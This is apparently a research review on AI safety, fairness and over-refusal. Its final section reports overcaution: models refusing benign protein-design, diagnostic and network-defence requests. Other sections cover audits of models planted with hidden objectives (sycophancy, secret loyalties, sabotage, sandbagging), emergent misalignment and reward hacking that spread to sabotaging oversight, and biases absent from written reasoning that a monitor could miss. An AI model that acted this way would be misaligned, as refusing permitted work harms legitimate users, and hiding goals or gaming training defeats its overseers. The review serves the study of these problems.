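The multiples ranged from 5 to 40 times the average difference, so this part of the study shows the effect of a large intervention, not that race affects the model's ordinary decisions. Two other tests are more worrying for a bank. In one, a second language model repeatedly rewrote the prompt and got Gemma to discriminate against applicants with Black-associated names without openly asking it to. In the other, retraining fewer than 6,000 parameters in a single layer produced consistent bias. A bank that checked only approval rates could miss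 how easily someone might bias its system.

Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for bias in how three small open-weight models represent a user's expertise. They built a direction from sentences by self-described experts and novices, then gave the models career questions from 20 occupations with an added statement of the user's race, gender or income. Some of these statements changed the projections onto this direction, even where the reading level of the answers hardly changed.

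The evidence for income is clearer than the evidence for race and gender. In the study's main text, the researchers describe racial and gender differences inside the models, but in the caption to their main chart they report no significant ones. In a separate hiring test, pushing the smallest model's activations towards expertise raised its hiring rate from 49.6% to 74.6%, and pushing them the other way lowered it to 24.8%, so the direction can affect decisions. But the researchers found no significant difference in hiring rates between demographic groups when they left the activations unchanged.

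An auditor who finds such a difference has a reason to investigate further, but hasn't yet shown that anyone was treated unfairly. If regulators penalized every internal difference, they would also penalize developers whose models make equal decisions.

### Reasons that leave out the cause

Karvonen and Marks already suspected that race and gender mattered. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to find influences on a model's decisions that nobody has thought of and that the model doesn't mention. A language model reads 30 sample applications and suggests factors that might matter. For each factor, it then writes two versions of many applications, one with the factor and one without, and the researchers compare the tested model's decisions.

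Suppose that adding fluent Spanish to resumes turns 60 rejections into acceptances and 20 acceptances into rejections. If Spanish made no difference, about as many decisions should change in each direction, so the imbalance is evidence that Spanish affects the decision. The researchers then check the model's reasoning in the cases where the decision changed. If the model cites Spanish as a reason in no more than 30% of those cases, they count it as an unmentioned bias.

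The tests covered seven models making decisions on hiring, loans and university admissions. The method found the race and gender biases again, mostly with effects of 2 to 6 percentage points, and some new ones. QwQ-32B accepted Spanish speakers 4 points more often for a job that didn't ask for Spanish. Two Gemma models approved more loans when the application had a formal tone. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 points more often than others, and cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where it had changed the outcome.

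To check the method, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to apply particular biases without mentioning them in its reasoning. The method detected 34 of the 40 biases. But it can't find a factor that the language model never suggests, and a factor it does find may be legitimate. For example, a lender might reasonably care whether an application is clear.

A model that mentions race isn't necessarily fairer than one that doesn't. One race-related factor appeared in 67.5% of Grok 4.1 Fast's responses, compared with 6% of GPT-4.1's. Grok's responses sometimes mentioned the factor only to dismiss it as irrelevant. The method discards factors that a model often mentions, so Grok appeared to have few unmentioned biases, but Arcuschin and colleagues say the underlying biases still exist.

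These findings matter for catastrophic risk too, because some developers monitor a model's written reasoning for signs of dangerous intent. If race can change a decision without appearing in the reasoning, a harmful goal might do the same. But Karvonen and Marks point out that a model can easily invent a plausible reason for rejecting a resume, whereas it may need the written steps to complete a difficult task. A complicated plan to escape human control might be such a task. So the hiring results are a good reason not to rely on written reasoning alone, but they can't show how often a monitor would miss such a plan.

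Arcuschin and colleagues' method needs only a model's inputs and outputs, so it is an alternative to interpretability in the usual sense. Auditors can use it on commercial models whose activations they can't see.

### Audits for hidden objectives

In 2025, Samuel Marks, who also co-wrote the hiring study, and other colleagues trained a model to pursue a form of reward hacking and to conceal this objective. Four teams who didn't know the objective then audited the model, and three of them found it (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026, *AuditBench*). This shows that such an audit can work, but four teams and one model are too few to show how often it would.

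In a different exercise, teams had to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests. Sheshadri and colleagues report that access to the models' inputs and outputs wasn't enough.

Human audits are also hard to repeat, because people who already know a model's hidden objective can't be tested on whether they would find it. For *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic had AI agents audit the same model that the four teams had examined. They found that interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to success, but outside auditors may have no legal right to either.

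In AuditBench, a much larger test, Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviors in versions of the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B. Some are close to present harms, such as flattering users, trying to make them emotionally attached, or inventing citations, though none of the 14 is racial or sex discrimination. Others are closer to catastrophic risk, such as a secret loyalty to Russia's interests or a habit of putting flaws into the reward systems used to train other AI.

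The researchers planted each behavior in two ways, by training on example conversations and on made-up documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, also in two ways. This produced 56 models. An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, audited each of them 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. The agent made ten guesses at the end of each audit, which counted as a success if any guess was right.

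| Tools in addition to ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue a piece of raw text, with a helper model writing many prompts | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's next message, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer for it, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Summaries of tests by Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
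| Pushing the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools didn't require access to activations. Interpretability tools helped mainly on the easier models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that were trained on documents and had the weaker training against confession, but lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points on models with the stronger training against confession.

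Tools often failed because the agent used them badly, not because they produced nothing useful. In audits where the agent could have the model continue raw text but had no helper, it didn't try this two-thirds of the time. Models that the researchers had pushed towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have, which gave the agent false leads. In another case, the model's planted behavior was to write code that passed particular tests without solving the problem. A sparse autoencoder produced features about competitive programming, but the agent didn't make the connection and asked general questions about puzzles.

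Sheshadri and colleagues think this gap may narrow as agents improve. But their scoring was generous. In practice, an auditor who reported ten possible faults would leave the developer to work out which one was real. Every model in the benchmark also had a planted behavior, so the success rates don't measure how often an auditor would wrongly flag a harmless model.

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested the audit that Anthropic uses before it releases a model. A person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage the company and correctly cleared two harmless ones. But the saboteurs hadn't learned to hide what they were doing. The test also measured the audit as a whole, so it doesn't show how much interpretability contributed.

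Methods other than interpretability may also expose hidden objectives. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained a model to admit factual mistakes and found that it then also admitted to hidden objectives, although those objectives came from its instructions rather than from training.

### Known attributes and unknown objectives

Bias is usually easier to audit for than a hidden objective because the auditor knows what to look for. An auditor who suspects racial bias can write pairs of applications that differ only in race, use them to find a direction for race in the model's activations, and measure whether the decisions change. An auditor looking for a hidden objective doesn't know what to put in the pairs, because the objective might be loyalty to a government, avoiding shutdown, or something nobody has thought of.

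Peng and colleagues argue that this difference explains the mixed record of sparse autoencoders. They think sparse autoencoders are often worse than simpler methods at detecting a concept a researcher already has in mind, but useful for discovering concepts nobody has named. Negative results support the first claim. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that adding sparse autoencoders didn't consistently beat simple methods at detecting known concepts in activations. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had invested in the technique, lowered its priority after results like these.

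If the second part is right, sparse autoencoders should help most with hidden objectives. In AuditBench they gave little benefit overall, but they did help with one model that had a hidden opposition to AI regulation. The agent found this opposition in 1 of 16 audits with ordinary chat and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. But it found it in 15 of 16 with two of the tools that needed no access to activations.

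There are also doubts about whether the features are real. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared trained sparse autoencoders with partly random versions. The random versions scored 0.87 for feature interpretability, against 0.90 for the trained ones, and did about as well at detecting concepts and editing behavior. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) cites a finding that only about 30% of features recur when researchers retrain a sparse autoencoder from a different random start.

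Tripathy and Buckmann knew there was a racial difference in their mortgage model but couldn't trace it to particular features. An audit for hidden objectives could fail in the same way, so an auditor who finds no feature for deception can't conclude that a model isn't deceptive.

Karvonen and Marks found biases that had developed without anyone planting them, whereas researchers planted the hidden objectives in these audits. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planted behaviors may be easier to find, because narrow retraining changes a small and recognizable part of a model's activations. An objective that developed gradually throughout training might not cause such a recognizable change. AuditBench's success rates may therefore overstate how often auditors would find natural objectives, even if better auditors would find more of the planted ones.

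The case for a synergy is still incomplete. Editing directions has reduced bias in laboratory tests, while interpretability tools have helped to find some planted objectives but haven't yet proved more useful than clever questioning. The case is stronger for an enabling relation, in which people and computing power from AI safety help to study discrimination. Marks worked on both the hiring study and AuditBench, and Tripathy and Buckmann did part of their research on mortgage bias with computing power from a grant meant for AI safety research.

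Auditing a model for bias is most like auditing it for hidden objectives when the auditor doesn't know which bias to look for. For example, nobody would have thought to test whether a model favored Spanish speakers for a job that didn't require Spanish. Researchers could test the synergy directly by giving the same auditors three kinds of models: some with natural biases nobody has yet identified, some with planted objectives, and some with neither. Half the auditors would see activations, and half would see only inputs and outputs. If the auditors who saw activations found more of the biases and more of the planted objectives, without wrongly flagging more of the harmless models, interpretability would have helped with both problems.

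Audits for natural objectives are harder to test because nobody knows the correct answer. A developer could have its auditors record their predictions before it releases a model, then compare them with any hidden behavior discovered over the following years.

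## How safety training and other safeguards affect fairness and privacy

A developer can try to correct a fault in a model through further training, or prevent it by removing text from the training data. Either step can unintentionally change how the model treats people. Most research on these side effects covers post-training as a whole, not only the part that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests. It shows how ordinary development affects fairness and privacy, but provides only indirect evidence about the effects of measures against catastrophic risk.

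### Hiring decisions before and after post-training

Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, had 29 language models choose between pairs of invented candidates for 177 occupations, which cover nearly half of American employment. Each model made 70,800 choices. The resumes stated each candidate's gender and race, and whether they had reported a disability. The researchers then estimated how much weight each model gave to these attributes and to education, experience, grades and skills.

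Their measure of bias is the log discrimination ratio, the natural logarithm of how often a model picks one group divided by how often it picks the other, when the candidates are otherwise identical. Zero means equal treatment. In the 20 post-trained models, the ratio for women compared with men was 0.119. Since e^0.119 is about 1.13, the models picked women 13% more often than men. In 100 choices between a woman and an otherwise identical man, they would pick the woman about 53 times. The ratio was 0.079 for Black candidates compared with white ones (8% more often) and −0.066 for disabled candidates (6% less often).

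To isolate the effect of post-training, Wang and colleagues compared ten post-trained models with their pre-trained versions. Post-training increased the advantage for women by 396%, the advantage for Black candidates by 413%, and the disability penalty by 152%. These large increases are from very small starting values; the ratio for women, for example, rose from 0.026 to 0.126.

Post-training also increased the weight on every qualification, by 235% to 352%. The pre-trained models chose almost at random, so nothing on a resume had much effect on their choices. Once a model's choices depend more on the resume, everything in it can carry more weight, including race and disability. One way to separate this general increase from a change specific to demographics is to calculate how much work experience would offset each demographic effect. The table does this using Wang and colleagues' estimates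 for the matched models.

| Group | Chance of beating an identical candidate from the other group, before | After | Equivalent in work experience, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 50.6% | 53.2% | 3.3 months' advantage | 3.8 months' advantage |
| Black candidates | 50.5% | 52.4% | 2.4 months' advantage | 2.9 months' advantage |
| Disabled candidates | 49.1% | 47.8% | 4.4 months' penalty | 2.6 months' penalty |

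Measured this way, the advantages for women and Black candidates grew only modestly, and the disability penalty shrank. The same is true when any other qualification is used for comparison. Women's advantage equaled about 1.2 years of education before post-training and 1.3 years after, while the disability penalty fell from 1.6 years to 0.9. Most of the headline increase therefore reflects models becoming more responsive to everything about a candidate. Even so, a disabled applicant loses to an otherwise identical rival more often than before post-training.

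*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) ran a similar comparison on ten pairs of models, most of which Wang and colleagues hadn't tested, and found the same imbalance. Qualifications explained 9.3% of the variation in the models' choices before post-training and 16.5% after. Demographic traits explained 1.5% before and 1.6% after.

However, they found much less consistent changes for race and gender. Post-training moved the average choice towards Black candidates by about one percentage point, but nearly all of this shift came from Gemma 3 and Granite 4. Before post-training, these two models had penalties of about 7 points against Black candidates, which post-training almost eliminated. Bone and colleagues signalled race and gender through names, whereas Wang and colleagues stated them outright, which may explain some of the difference.

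After post-training, however, eight of the ten models became less favorable to candidates over 45 compared with those under 35, and the average fell by 3.6 points. The share of cases in which at least nine of the ten models would usually reject the same candidate also rose, from 5.6% to 17.3%. If one employer's model rejects a candidate, nearly every other employer's model may therefore reject her too. Much of this agreement probably comes from better recognition of strong candidates, but the older group faced this kind of exclusion 20.1% of the time, compared with 14.5% for the younger group.

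Wang and colleagues suspect that disability fares badly because the post-training data contains less about it. They examined 110,295 safety examples used to train Olmo 3, a model whose developers published all its data. Disability came up in 4.6% of them, race in 5.1% and gender in 5.8%. Examples that argued for equal treatment were 34% less common for disability than for gender, and 40% less common than for race.

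This is a plausible cause, and it is the part of the study closest to safety training, because many of the examples teach a model to resist jailbreaks. But these safety examples make up only about 5% of Olmo 3's examples at that stage of post-training, and nobody retrained the model to see whether more examples about disability would help. Training one copy without the safety examples and another with a balanced set would show how much of the bias comes from safety training.

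A model's effect on fairness also depends on what it replaces. In experiments that sent matched, invented applications to human employers, disabled applicants got 41% fewer positive responses and Black applicants 32% fewer. These figures aren't strictly comparable with the models' results, because the employers decided whether to respond to each application, while the models had to choose one of two candidates. Still, a company could reduce its bias against disabled people by switching to a model, even if the model is somewhat biased against them too.

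### Prejudice that training leaves in place

An applicant's writing may reveal her race even if she never states it, and efforts to make models less abusive have a poor record with minority dialects. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021), Xu, Pathak and colleagues tested several such methods and found that they made language models worse at handling African American English and text that mentioned minorities. The researchers blamed the data used to recognize abuse, in which harmless posts in African American English were often labeled "toxic".

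Human feedback seemed a better method because people could judge whole answers. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, tested whether training with human feedback removed racial prejudice from language models. They measured overt prejudice by asking models directly about African Americans. For covert prejudice, they showed the models tweets in African American English or standard English and asked what the writer was like, without mentioning race.

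Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which was trained without human feedback, with its successor GPT-3.5, which was trained with it. They rated the adjectives each model chose from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). The overt rating, based on what the model said about Black people, rose from 0.22 to 1.05. The covert rating, based on how it judged speakers of African American English, went from −1.15 to −1.03, a change small enough to be chance. Human feedback did not measurably worsen the covert prejudice, but it widened the gap between the two ratings. In hypothetical trials where the defendant's own words were the only evidence, the models convicted speakers of African American English 68.7% of the time and speakers of standard English 62.1%.

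Newer models have the same problem. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three post-trained models score pairs of tweets with the same meaning but different dialects on traits such as intelligence and rudeness. The bias was much larger when a model was given both tweets together, as it might be when ranking job applicants. Naming the dialect made the bias worse, which contradicts Hofmann and colleagues' finding that models show less bias when race is explicit.

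Kondapally and colleagues also tried to reduce the gap directly by training a model to give both tweets in a pair the same scores. This narrowed the gap on several traits when the model was given one tweet at a time, which was the setting closest to its training, but not reliably when it was given both.

Safeguards can react to dialect. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, found that two open-weight models refused more often when a user said he was Black, but almost never refused when the instruction was in African American or Singaporean English. Answers to the dialect prompts were also more negative about politics and religion. The researchers changed only a line of instruction, which they wrote with a language model's help, so real speakers might get different results. They also didn't test requests for anything like weapon instructions. If the same gap appeared for such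 requests, it would be a weakness in a catastrophic-risk safeguard as well as unequal treatment, and closing it would help with both.

### Training a model to agree

In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) ran the broadest early test of side effects. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They trained four small models on a public set of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers, and tested them at each stage of training.

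| What they tested | Average change after training |
|---|---|
| Recognizing wrong actions | 31% better |
| Abusive language | Negligible |
| Agreeing with stereotypes | 150% more often |
| Choosing true answers | 25% less accurate |
| Revealing private details | 12% more often |

In the stereotype test, the model was asked whether it agreed with a prejudiced statement. In the privacy test, the user gave the model a secret to keep and then asked for it. A model can fail both tests by agreeing or complying too readily, which is the explanation Li and colleagues favor. Their results are better evidence about training for helpfulness than about training for safety. The largest model tested had about 7 billion parameters, and developers now use far more elaborate training data.

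Later work suggests that the effect depends on what the training rewards. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), stereotyped answers rose from 1.82% to 11.15% after reinforcement learning that improved a model's reasoning. The proposed explanation is that the rewards were unrelated to fairness. *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization* (2026) added examples of privacy-protecting answers to the preference data. The models then assigned a lower probability to completing planted secrets, a common measure of memorization. Preference training therefore doesn't inevitably cause the damage that Li and colleagues measured, but developers have to include privacy and fairness on purpose.

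### Small faults that spread

The best argument that safety training could reduce both kinds of harm comes from experiments in which researchers trained a model to behave badly. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks with answers that contained undisclosed security flaws. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including statements that AI should enslave humans. On a wider set that they had chosen in advance, the rate was about 6%. The original model almost never gave such answers.

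This is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior leads to many others. When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class, the model learned to write the same code without becoming hostile elsewhere. Whether the behavior spreads seems to depend on what it implies about the assistant's character. Writing insecure code implies malice if the assistant is secretly sabotaging a customer's program, but not if it is helping a teacher.

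Other researchers soon found the same effect with training data much closer to present harms. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced it with bad medical advice and reckless financial advice, in models with as few as half a billion parameters. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers used sparse autoencoders to find a "toxic persona" feature that controlled much of the misaligned behavior. Training on a few hundred good examples restored the model. In January 2026, *Nature* published an expanded version of Betley and colleagues' work, which reported misalignment rates of up to 50% in some models.

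The experiments mostly show that adding a fault can cause wider misbehavior, which doesn't mean that fixing everyday faults protects against severe ones. The model that recovered after a few hundred good examples was recovering from damage the researchers had just done.

The most realistic evidence comes from Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where cheating was rewarded. As it learned to cheat, it also began to cooperate with imaginary attackers and to sabotage research meant to detect cheating. Preventing the cheating also prevented these other behaviors. This supports a synergy for this fault, since correcting it gives customers code that works and makes the model less likely to work against its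 overseers.

Two other results from the same experiment complicate this. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, which is an everyday fault, but the wider and more severe misbehavior largely disappeared. When they gave the misaligned model ordinary safety training based on chat, it behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved when it carried out tasks on its own, so the remaining misbehavior was harder to notice.

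The case that fixing present harms also reduces catastrophic risk is strongest for faults that look deliberate, such as cheating or knowingly giving bad advice. Many present harms don't look deliberate. A model that understands African American English badly, for example, lacks a skill, and there is no good reason to expect that teaching it the dialect would make it less likely to resist shutdown. Li and colleagues' models even agreed with more stereotypes as they became better at recognizing wrongdoing. A direct test would train matched models with and without discriminatory decisions among their training examples, check each for sabotage and deception, then remove the discrimination and check again.

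### Removing text before training

Developers can also keep dangerous information out of a model's training data. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered out documents about biological threats before training models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtering hardly changed the models' scores on unrelated tests. Further training can often undo a model's refusals, but these models still had little knowledge of biological threats after training on 300 million tokens of relevant text. However, a filtered model can use dangerous information if someone puts it in the prompt.

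Depending on the subject, the filter may also remove useful information. A paper on how a virus spreads may help an attacker, but it may also help a nurse plan a hospital's isolation ward. General tests include few virology questions, so their average scores wouldn't show much of what the nurse loses. Researchers could compare how well doctors and public health workers do their ordinary tasks with filtered and unfiltered models.

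Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, examined C4, a widely used collection of web text whose creators had tried to filter out abusive language by removing every page that contained a word from a list. The filter removed 42% of documents in African American English and 6.2% of those in white-aligned English. It was also unusually likely to remove pages that mentioned gay or lesbian people, though many of those pages were harmless. Haq and Saldías cite later work that found African American Language in only 0.007% to 0.18% of documents in major datasets, partly because of filters for quality and abuse. Such filters may spare some users from insults but leave others with a model that understands them less well.

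Removing abusive text from pre-training data can make later safety training harder. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that small models pre-trained on data that included some abusive text from the forum 4chan represented abuse more distinctly, which made it easier to suppress afterwards. It is unclear whether the same holds for weapons knowledge, where the danger is the information itself and not the tone.

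The biology filter helps reduce catastrophic risk but has not been shown to affect discrimination, and the word list does not address pathogens. A developer can reduce the damage from the word list by checking, before training starts, which dialects it removes.

### Defences that interfere with each other

Some conflicts come from the mathematics of training, so better data alone won't remove them. The best known involve privacy and robustness to hostile inputs.

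Developers usually make a model robust through adversarial training. They alter each training example slightly, in whatever way most confuses the model, and train the model to give the right answer anyway. The model has to fit the area around each example as well as the example itself, so single examples can influence it more. Song, Shokri and Mittal found in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (2019) that this made it easier to work out whether a particular record was in the training data, increasing an attacker's advantage over guessing by up to 4.5 times. If the records came from a cancer clinic, learning that someone's record was among them would reveal that person's diagnosis.

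*Robust and Private Learning of Halfspaces* (Ghazi et al., 2021) proves that learning a halfspace that is both robust and private takes more training examples than achieving either property alone. A halfspace is one of the simplest classifiers, a straight boundary with one class on each side.

Suppose every point lies at least 10 millimetres from the best boundary. Differential privacy adds noise to the training, which might shift the boundary by 5 millimetres and still leave every point on the correct side. But if an attacker can move each point by 9 millimetres, the boundary can shift by only 1 millimetre before some attacks succeed. The developer can reduce the effect of the noise by collecting more examples, but in some fields there aren't any more to collect.

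Privacy also conflicts with accuracy for small groups. In the common method of private training, the model computes a correction from each example, written gᵢ. The method shortens any correction longer than a limit C, adds the corrections from a batch of B examples together, and adds random noise:

g = (1/B) × [Σ gᵢ × min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + noise]

Differentially private training limits how much any one person's data can influence a model, then adds noise to hide the influence that remains. But a model usually makes larger errors on people it has rarely seen, so their data calls for larger corrections, and the limit cuts these down more. The noise is also the same size for everyone. If 9,900 patients in a dataset share one skin tone and 100 have another, the noise is far larger in proportion to what the model can learn from the 100. *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*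 (Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov, 2019) found that in programs that classify faces by gender, private training reduced accuracy more for darker-skinned faces than for lighter-skinned ones.

Making a model fairer can also weaken privacy. Chang and Shokri (2021), in *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Fairness*, found that forcing a model to be equally accurate for all groups exposed more about the disadvantaged group's training records, because the model had to memorize more about that group's few members.

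Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2024) surveyed how defences against one risk affect other risks in *SoK: Unintended Interactions among Machine Learning Defenses and Risks*. They think most of these interactions come from overfitting, where a model does better on its training examples than on new ones, and from memorization of individual examples. A defence that changes how much a model memorizes will also affect any other risk that depends on memorization. This idea lets a developer predict conflicts, but it is a conjecture, and most of the evidence for it comes from classifiers much smaller than a frontier model.

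Some newer results are more encouraging. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) presents a way to protect the privacy of people whose preferences a developer uses in post-training, and the method performs nearly as well as ordinary training on several benchmarks. Average performance can hide a loss for a small group, as it did with the face classifiers, so separate scores for dialect speakers or disabled users would strengthen the result.

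The most important question for catastrophic risk is whether defences against jailbreaks affect privacy and fairness in the same way as the older defences for classifiers. A model that resists jailbreaks is less likely to help someone make a weapon, but if the defence also made it leak more of its training data, that would be a conflict in the strict sense. A developer could test this by training the same language model with and without such a defence, then comparing successful weapon jailbreaks, leaked personal records and accuracy for each group.

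## Over-refusal and who bears its cost

Developers of frontier models try to block requests whose answers could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer network, and they block some harmless requests too. A model over-refuses when it declines a request it could have answered safely and helpfully. *OR-Bench* (2024), a test of this problem, gives the example of a shopkeeper who wants to know which shoplifting methods to look out for. If a safeguard works, everyone benefits a little from a lower chance of catastrophe, but the people who lose useful answers are those whose harmless questions resemble dangerous ones.

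### How a model comes to refuse

A refusal can come from the model itself or from a separate filter. In post-training, developers reward the model for declining dangerous requests, and it may learn to decline similar but harmless ones too. The filters, called classifiers, are smaller AI systems. Some check the user's request before the model answers, and others check the answer as the model writes it.

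Anthropic uses both methods for Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. This "safety margin" makes the classifiers more likely to catch a dangerous request that looks almost innocent. Fable 5 had a larger margin for cybersecurity than any earlier Claude model, and at first its classifiers blocked nearly all biology requests.

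Dangerous and legitimate requests look alike because they often involve the same work. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, which scientists can make only by growing the pathogen the vaccine protects against. A doctor treating a farm worker for pesticide poisoning may need to know how nerve agents act, because some pesticides attack the same enzyme. A security engineer removing a malicious program has to understand how it hides, as its author did.

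Even a close look at a user may not show whether they mean harm. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) reports that in May 2026, someone affiliated with a military research institute asked Claude to draft a grant application for making the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Such research can have a legitimate purpose. According to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, Anthropic closed the accounts in this and similar cases because the users had also concealed what they were doing, but it couldn't tell whether they meant any harm.

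### A rare danger and many false alarms

Even an accurate filter blocks far more legitimate requests than dangerous ones if dangerous requests are rare. Suppose users send a model a million biology requests, of which 10 are dangerous. The filter catches 99% of the dangerous requests and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the others. It therefore blocks about 10 dangerous requests (10 × 0.99) and about 5,000 legitimate ones (999,990 × 0.005). The table shows how these invented figures change with the error rate.

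| Legitimate requests wrongly blocked | Dangerous requests stopped | Legitimate requests blocked | Share of blocked requests that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | About 10 | About 5,000 | 1 in 500 |
| 0.05% | About 10 | About 500 | 1 in 50 |
| 0.001% | About 10 | About 10 | 1 in 2 |

Cutting the rate of wrongly refused legitimate requests from 0.5% to 0.05% lets through 4,500 more of them per million, without letting through any more dangerous ones. Raising the catch rate for dangerous requests from 99% to 100% would stop one more per ten million requests.

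The average error rate also doesn't show whose requests get blocked. If virologists sent 10,000 of the million requests and all 5,000 errors were among them, the filter would block half of their requests while its overall error rate stayed at 0.5%.

Anthropic's measurements show this kind of concentration. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an early set of classifiers raised refusals on ordinary Claude traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. But they wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in a general knowledge exam and 26.05% of those in GPQA, an exam for experts. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of protection, so some of the errors came from the classifiers' limited ability to interpret chemistry.

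### What the tests have found

*XSTest* (2023), the first benchmark for over-refusal, has 250 safe prompts that superficially resemble unsafe ones, such as a question about Harry Potter's criminal history. *XSTest* concluded that models were too sensitive to particular words. *OR-Bench* followed with 80,000 automatically generated prompts. Across 32 models, those with stronger safety training tended to refuse more harmless requests.

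Unlike those two benchmarks, *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) is about professional science. It tested 19 models in May 2026 on 47 sets of three requests about designing proteins. The requests in a set described the same task but named different targets. In one set, the protein had to bind to a human protein in the benign request, to a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium in the borderline request, and to a bacterial toxin in the dual-use request. *RefusalBench* also included 15 requests that openly aimed at harm, which any well-designed model should refuse.

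| Model | Refused benign requests | Refused dual-use requests | Refused openly harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 17.0% | 96% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.9% | 1.3% |

Gemini and Grok refused nearly all the openly harmful requests and fewer than 4% of the benign ones, so a model can refuse plain requests for harm without also refusing ordinary research. However, because the harmful requests were direct, the results don't show which of these models would best resist someone who spent weeks trying to deceive it.

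Weidener and colleagues score each model by its refusal rate on dual-use requests minus its refusal rate on benign ones. Grok scores highest at 0.787, while Claude Opus 4.7 scores only 0.234. The score treats every refusal of a dual-use request as correct, which is doubtful because these requests came with a legitimate research purpose. For example, a protein that binds to a toxin could be the start of an antidote. The refusal rate on benign requests is therefore better evidence about over-refusal, though it covers only protein design.

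### Costs to researchers, clinicians and defenders

*Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) describes a test, run with the molecular biologist Joshua Quick, that asked several models how to remove human DNA from patients' samples so that laboratories can identify the infection. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Open-weight models answered, and Quick graded the best two answers at 85%, above the 75% he gave Claude Opus 5. This was only one question, but it was about diagnosing disease, and the refusal protected nobody because other models readily gave the information.

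Clinicians and patients lost some access too. When Fable 5 launched, its filter caught everyday questions about symptoms and laboratory results. A less capable model answered them instead, which is a smaller loss than a refusal. The difference could matter for a puzzling set of test results, though it may not for an easy question.

The evidence is better for people who defend computer networks. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 real requests from a competition in which American students protect live systems from professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the requests, counting answers too vague to use. They refused 43.8% of requests for help making systems harder to break into and 34.3% of requests to analyze malicious software, but none of the requests to read activity logs. They refused 21.8% of requests when students said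 they had permission, compared with 11.6% when students did not. Campbell and colleagues suspect that models treat such statements as a warning sign because attackers make them too.

Newer models may do better or worse at this, but over-refusal would matter more now that companies use AI agents for security work. While a student who gets a refusal can look the answer up, an agent that gets one overnight may leave the system exposed until someone notices.

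Over-refusal can also weaken defenses against catastrophe. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested models on screening biological sequences for hazards, a task meant to stop people from making dangerous ones. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to assess 82.8% of the toxins and 37.6% of the harmless sequences. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 76.4% and 6.6%, respectively. If refusals were counted as warnings, Sonnet 5 would flag more than a third of harmless orders, and a laboratory would soon stop using it. Claude Haiku 4.5 assessed every sequence but flagged none of the toxins.

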